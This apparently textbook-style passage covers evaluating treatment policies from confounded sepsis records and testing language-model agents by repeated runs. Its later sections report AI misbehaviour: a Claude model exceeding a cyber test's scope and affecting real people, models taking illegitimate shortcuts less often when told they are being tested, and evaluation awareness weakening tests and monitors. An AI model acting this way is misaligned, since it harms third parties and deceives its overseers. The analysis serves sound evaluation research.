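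Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, but nobody records which ones. Doctors can see the difference, so they treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises survival from 50% to 60% in severe cases, while survival is 90% in mild cases with or without it.

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 360 |
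| In the records | 500 | 330 (66%) | 500 | 410 (82%) |

An analyst using the records would estimate that 66% of patients would survive if doctors treated everyone and 82% if they treated no one. The true figures are 75% and 70%, so the analyst would choose the worse policy.

Importance weighting doesn't correct the estimate, because the records leave out severity. In the records, doctors treat half of all patients, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate stays at 66%. If the records included severity, treated severe cases would get a weight of 1/0.8 and treated mild cases 1/0.2, and the estimate would be 75%.

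Jing and Nakahira, whose certificate for hidden road conditions appeared in the nine-room case, write out the difference in general. Let w be the hidden cause, s the recorded state and a the action. The records show the next state s′ with probability

$$P_{\text{records}}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\sum_w P(w \mid s)\,\pi_b(a \mid s,w)\,P(s' \mid s,a,w)}{\sum_w P(w \mid s)\,\pi_b(a \mid s,w)}$$

whereas a new policy that can't see w will meet

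$$P_{\text{use}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_w P(w \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,w)$$

In the example, 80% of treated patients in the records are severe cases. If doctors treated everyone, only 50% would be.

More data won't reveal the mistake. Suppose that in a second hospital all patients are equally ill, doctors choose whom to treat by tossing a coin, and treatment lowers survival from 82% to 66%. Its records would look exactly like those of the first hospital, where treatment helps, so the two can't be distinguished by any calculation on the records. This is why Gottesman and colleagues say that the claim to have measured every confounder has to rest on medical knowledge.

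### Limiting the influence of the hidden cause

An analyst can instead assume that the hidden cause has only a limited influence and calculate the worst case within that limit. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) do this in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. They assume that, for two patients with identical records, the odds of choosing one treatment over another differ by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, the hidden cause has no influence. In the example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 in severe cases and 1 to 4 in mild ones, so the true Γ is 16.

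To estimate survival if everyone were treated, we need to know how many of the 500 untreated patients would have survived with treatment. Among the treated patients, 66% survived, or odds of 1.94. Under the limit, the untreated patients' odds of survival with treatment would have been between 1.94/Γ and 1.94Γ. If Γ is 2, between 49% and 80% of them would have survived. Averaging this with the 66% gives a range of 58% to 73% for treating everyone.

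| Assumed Γ | Survival if all are treated | Survival if none are treated | Better policy, according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 82% | Treat no one |
| 2 | 58–73% | 76–86% | Treat no one |
| 3 | 53–76% | 71–88% | Undecided |
| 16 | 38–81% | 52–90% | Undecided |

An analyst who assumed that Γ was at most 2 would still choose the wrong policy, and would claim without justification to have allowed for hidden causes. With the correct Γ, both ranges contain the true values but are too wide to support a decision.

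The problem grows quickly when the hidden cause affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment does nothing and half of all patients do well. Suppose that at each step doctors have a 0.59 probability of treating a patient who will do well and a 0.41 probability of treating one who won't, which corresponds to a Γ of 2. After ten decisions, 97% of the patients who were treated every time do well, compared with 3% of those who were never treated. Off-policy evaluation would give those figures as the values of always treating and never treating.

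They therefore assume that the hidden cause affects only one decision, at a known time. They tested their bound on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and up to five decisions, comparing a policy that gives antibiotics immediately with one that withholds them at first. A hidden factor affected only the first decision, changing the probability of antibiotics from 31% to 69% (a true Γ of 5).

The bound showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies every bad outcome by Γ and divides every good one by Γ, showed this only up to 1.75. It is looser because it allows altered probabilities that don't add up to 1.

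The better bound was therefore barely tight enough to support the right decision in this simulation. At a Γ of 5.6, the hidden factor could change the probability of antibiotics from 30% to 70%. For a real hospital, doctors would have to judge that no unrecorded factor had a stronger influence than that. The records couldn't confirm their judgment, because they fit every value of Γ.

The assumption about a single decision also cannot be tested from the records. Namkoong and colleagues argue that unrecorded conditions mainly affect the first choice of antibiotics, and that trained staff then follow standard protocols. This is much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust throughout a stay according to how the patient looks and responds. Long stays are hard to evaluate even without this problem. The team found that too few patients matched the new policy beyond about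 ten decisions.

### Using imperfect readings of the hidden cause

A proxy variable is a recorded quantity that depends on the hidden cause. Jing and Nakahira cite several methods that use proxies to evaluate policies in POMDPs. With such methods, two imperfect readings of a patient's severity can sometimes replace the missing record, even if nobody knows how accurate either reading is.

Suppose the hospital's files contain a nurse's note and a blood test, both made before treatment. Each flags 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, but the analyst doesn't know these rates. Among treated patients, the records would show:

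| Nurse's note | Blood test positive | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 76.5% | 61.8% |
| Not flagged | 50% | 75% |

The analyst looks for two numbers, h₊ for a positive test and h₋ for a negative one, whose average matches the survival rate in both rows:

$$0.765\,h_+ + 0.235\,h_- = 0.618, \qquad 0.5\,h_+ + 0.5\,h_- = 0.75$$

The solution is h₊ = 0.5 and h₋ = 1. Because these numbers give the right average for two different mixtures of severe and mild cases, they give it for any mixture. Half of all patients test positive, so the estimated survival if everyone were treated is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 75%, which is correct. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 70%.

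This works only if severity is the sole link between the two readings. The blood test must also not influence who gets treated, except through severity, and the note must have no separate connection with survival. If the nurse had copied the test result, the method would give 68% for treating everyone and 79% for treating no one, and the analyst would again choose wrongly. The analyst would easily notice complete copying in the files but could miss partial copying, because two readings of the same severity should agree fairly often anyway.

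In a POMDP, observations from different times can serve as the two readings, and the method has to solve equations of this kind for each decision. The assumptions are hard to defend in intensive care, where doctors order blood tests because they are worried, read the results, and change the treatment, which then affects the next test.

Methods for missing outcomes are easier to test than methods for missing causes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) deleted between 20% and 80% of the rewards from 13,943 sepsis records, then compared its estimates with an estimate from the complete data. Researchers could also delete a recorded cause and check whether a proxy method corrects for its absence, but success would not show that the method works for causes that nobody recorded.

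### Randomised trials

A randomised trial breaks the link between the hidden cause and the treatment. If a coin toss decides who is treated, both groups contain about the same proportion of severe cases, whether or not anyone can identify them. In the example, survival rates in the trial would be close to the true 75% and 70%. The trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The remaining assumptions are that enough patients receive the treatment assigned to them and that future patients resemble those in the trial, though the second can't be checked from the trial's records.

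Trials have tested one general feature of the AI Clinician's advice, relying more on vasopressors and less on fluid. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that two sufficiently large randomised trials found no improvement in survival from starting vasopressors early in all patients. Studies based on records had conflicting results, which the review attributes mainly to differences in severity and in definitions. These findings remove some of the outside support for the AI Clinician's advice, but they don't refute it, because the AI Clinician adjusts doses to each patient.

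A newer learned policy, from the OVISS study, recommends when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first drug. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the policy would start vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 μg/kg/min, whereas doctors waited until 0.37. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advises caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier trials would suggest. Those trials estimated the risk of death with vasopressin-type drugs at 0.95 times the risk without them, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Better timing or an unrecorded cause could explain the larger estimated benefit.

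*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial, VASSPR, that assigns whole hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 μg/kg/min. The trial could show whether starting earlier saves lives, but it wouldn't test the learned policy, which chooses a start time for each patient.

### Advice that doctors may change

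Newer systems still rely on records for most of their evidence. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices of fluids and vasopressors. A second network selects whichever of the model's suggestions has the best predicted outcome. Because the suggestions stay close to what doctors do, the evaluation should have more patients whose recorded treatment matches the system's choices.

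The estimated gain over the doctors was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The estimate was "doubly robust", meaning it combines importance weights with predicted outcomes and needs only one of the two to be right. But neither corrects for a hidden cause, as Namkoong and colleagues point out, so the interval doesn't include that source of error.

All these estimates also assume that doctors follow the policy. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors use the advice they are given. The researchers first evaluated their system using weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients. It scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors overall (interval 1.22 to 4.61). In patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower, although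 the interval (−6.24 to 1.38) includes zero. The overall score therefore did not show the lower estimate for the cases where doctors most want help.

They then gave written descriptions of six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians and randomly varied the form of the advice. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Doctors without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a single recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. If the doctors who saw a recommendation had always followed it, their figure would have been 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many doctors chose a treatment that was close to the recommended one but often better. Evaluating the policy alone would not have revealed this. However, the experiment measured agreement with experts and involved no real patients.

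The AI Clinician has moved from old records to live data. Veeva's registry listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a study in which the system runs in real time in intensive care and senior doctors evaluate it. The study has 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. A listing by Syfrah with the same exclusion criteria, apparently for the same study, names two London hospital trusts as the sites and classifies the study as observational. Such a study can show whether the system works with live data and find recommendations that doctors consider dangerous, but it has too few patients and no random assignment, so it can't establish whether following the advice would save lives.

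## Language-model agents tested by repeated runs

In a language-model agent, a large language model (a neural network that produces text) works through a task by writing commands, reading the results and writing more. Nobody has a complete model of the computers, websites and people that these agents deal with, so most of the evidence about the agents comes from test runs. A developer can give an agent the same task a hundred times to see whether the result changes.

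### A policy that reads and writes text

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an agent as a policy model, a set of tools and a harness, which is the software that connects them and runs the process. The model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. For example, it earns a reward if a program it has repaired passes a set of tests.

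The agent's observations are its instructions and the results its tools return. Its actions are the text it writes, including commands to those tools. Much of the state is hidden, such as the contents of files it hasn't opened, the condition of a remote server, and what the user really wanted. The task is therefore a POMDP, although nobody can write down its states or probabilities. The harness usually feeds the record of the run, up to some maximum length, back to the model, so the policy has a memory.

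The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, h, the network computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i. The software then picks token i with probability

$$\pi(i \mid h) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. One different token early in a run can lead to a different command, a different result and a different ending.

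### Why identical runs differ

A developer can turn off this random choice by always taking the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). The output can still vary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that companies process many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking.

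*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this effect across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With greedy decoding, accuracy varied substantially in the 16-bit format BF16, moderately in another 16-bit format, and hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding is more likely to change the output of longer runs. If it changes one token in 10,000 on average, a run of 20,000 tokens has an 86% chance of at least one change.

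These papers call any such variation "nondeterminism". In the sense used for the intruder aircraft, the term fits batch size better than sampling, because batch size depends on other customers' traffic, whereas the formula above gives the sampling probabilities. Engineers can remove the rounding differences with special software, but *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) cautions that a repeatable model may still be wrong. A test that always gives the same output also doesn't show what the agent would do with a slightly reworded instruction.

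Other variation comes from the task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three sources of variation: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan. The overall plan may be the most stable part of an agent's behavior. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each. On scales where 1 means identical runs, the order in which agents used their tools scored 0.87, while details such as search terms and date formats scored 0.69. A small difference in detail that is harmless in a search can be serious in a command that deletes files.

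### Succeeding every time

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals pᵏ, so an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 99.999999% for the same agent over eight runs. Pass@k is useful when a person can check the answers and keep a correct one, but it is a poor guide to safety because a success doesn't undo the damage from failed runs.

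An evaluator has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the standard unbiased estimate is the proportion of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With ten runs and k = 8, this estimate is 1 if every run succeeds, 0.2 if nine do and 0.02 if eight do. For a task with p = 0.9, the estimate averages to the correct value of 0.43 over many batches of ten runs, but no single batch gives a figure close to that. Even averaged over 100 such tasks, the estimate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives exact variances for calculating such margins.

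A benchmark's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the others, its average is 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%. The average doesn't show which tasks the agent performs reliably.

### Recent measurements

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran each task five times. Overall, 19.3% of runs passed, and 13.8% of tasks passed all five. If all tasks had been equally hard, only about 0.03% would have passed all five, so the successes were concentrated in a few tasks. Still, only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time.

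*AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 software scenarios. The model's overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but it passed half the scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at multi-stage analytical tasks. The table includes its results for one agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, on one group of tasks.

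| Source | Runs per task | Tasks | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 87 | 12 | 12 | 63 |
| *AgentLens* | 5 | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | 3 | 48 | 15 | 11 | 22 |

An "always passed" result of five passes out of five is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Some failures are also not due to chance. On another group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, 11 of 13 agents never got a task right three times in a row, and the best agent did so on only two tasks.

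More capable models can be much more consistent across repeated runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of system failures, with three attempts per case. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2–7 percentage points, but the share solved in some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. With Luna, one agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in its three passes, so a comparison based on one pass could easily pick the wrong agent.

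Repeated runs may also share a condition that nobody recorded, as the taxiing aircraft's images shared the same light. The *Trust Layer* evaluation ran the model Sonnet in two separate campaigns with the same configuration. Scores varied between repeats on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one campaign and on 23 (46%) of a 50-task subset in the other. At the first campaign's rate, a random subset of 50 would have included about 13 varying tasks. The cause of the difference is unclear, but an error margin calculated from either campaign alone would not have accounted for it.

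### When a test looks different from ordinary use

All these measurements rely on the agent acting in use as it does in tests. This is doubtful if the agent can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, contains two kinds of evidence about this, the first of which is what the model writes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

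The other kind comes from inside the network. Investigators used interpretability tools, which look for recognisable information in a network's internal activity, on transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little indication of how the choices changed. A model might behave better in a test, or it might take less care because it treats the consequences as unreal.

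*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this effect directly in a small outside experiment. Models received a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, and in some runs the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This statement reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) from 34% to 7%, but that of Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so the experiment doesn't show that it behaves well whenever it is tested.

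Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 7% of runs that look like tests to it and 34% of runs that don't. If nine in ten test runs look like tests, the measured rate is 9.7%. If only one in ten runs in ordinary use looks like a test, the rate there is 31.3%. More test runs would only bring the estimate closer to 9.7%.

The problem can be stated exactly. Let h be the complete history of a run, meaning everything the agent received and did. The same policy operates in tests and in use, so its action probabilities cancel when we compare how likely h is in each:

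$$\frac{P_{\text{use}}(h)}{P_{\text{test}}(h)} = \prod_t \frac{E_{\text{use}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{E_{\text{test}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}$$

Here E is the probability that the surroundings return observation oₜ after action aₜ and the earlier history hₜ. The instructions count as the first observation. If this ratio is never more than C, and harm can be recognised from the history, the failure rate in use is at most C times the failure rate in tests. With C = 10, a failure rate of at most 0.1% in tests means a rate of at most 1% in use. But if a harmful history can occur in use and never in the tests, no finite C exists, and the tests give no limit on the failure rate in use.

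In the sepsis research, the patients were the same and the policy changed, and the researchers could at least estimate how often doctors chose each dose. Here the policy is the same and the environment changes, and the missing probabilities are those of everything outside the agent.

### Anthropic's case for low risk

Serious incidents have already happened during testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 10% to 36%, but it applies only to this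 kind of task under these conditions.

Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they were aware of being evaluated. A lower failure count fits both explanations, so repeating the same test wouldn't settle the disagreement.

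Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. Like the safety case for the delivery vehicle, the report divides this conclusion into smaller claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

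Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

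The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The review also predates Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic again rated as low risk in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but calls such ratings "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgment.

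METR based its conclusion on limited capabilities, so its argument gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the models' behaviour gets no worse.

### Runtime rules and learned Markov chains

Some researchers have adapted methods from the earlier cases to these agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules that a program checks while the agent works. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots.

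People had to foresee those hazards before they could write the rules. When a language model wrote the rules for the household robots instead, the rules caught about 71% of the hazards. Checking actions against rules is also weaker than using shields like those in the grid worlds, which computed whether a safe action would still be available later.

*Pro2Guard* (2025), by the same group with Jiali Wei, tries to predict unsafe behavior before it happens. It describes each moment of a run by a few facts, such as whether a stove is on, and builds a Markov chain from recorded runs, as the delivery vehicle's verification team did. During a new run, it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if this exceeds a chosen threshold. With a low threshold, it intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe household tasks. In driving simulations, it predicted every collision and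 traffic violation, up to 38.66 seconds ahead.

These results depend on which facts are chosen, because leaving out an important one can distort the predicted risk, as it could for the delivery vehicle. A new version of the model, a different harness or the interventions themselves can also change the probabilities.

Household robots and cars suit these methods because engineers can list the relevant objects and define a collision. For a general agent with internet access, engineers can't list all the websites, programs and people it might encounter, so a model checker has no environment to analyse. They also can't write "cause no harm" as a condition that a program can check. A program can check a narrower rule, such as "never delete a file outside the project folder", but an agent could obey that rule and still publish private data. In the AISI test, people had to judge what the evaluation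 had been meant to allow before they could decide which actions were unsanctioned.

### Can test runs support a high-stakes claim?

Relying on statistics is easiest to justify for ordinary work with a clear measure of success. A developer can draw test tasks from real requests, repeat them on separate days, and publish how much the results vary. If the agent can't distinguish these tasks from real use, the results are evidence about real use in the same way as the Racetrack results. Supporters can add that nobody expects test runs to be enough on their own. Anthropic combines them with studies of the model's internal activity, experience with earlier models, and monitoring.

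Critics can reply that high-stakes claims concern failures too rare to appear in tests. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, a developer needs about three million runs without a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If each run reads a million tokens and writes 50,000, three million runs cost $30 million. The developer would have to repeat the tests for each new model, and Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within a few months in 2026. Even a perfect result would apply only to histories like those in the tests.

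The critics are right about rare catastrophes if test runs are the only evidence. Records of real use avoid part of the problem, because developers don't have to simulate use, and a widely used agent can complete three million runs quickly. However, a monitor has to detect the failures. If it detects a fraction d of them and reports none in n independent runs, the failure rate is below about 3/(nd) at 95% confidence. With three million runs and a monitor that detects half of all failures, the limit is about two in a million. Developers usually estimate d by planting known failures in the records, but these may be easier to detect than kinds of failure nobody has thought of.
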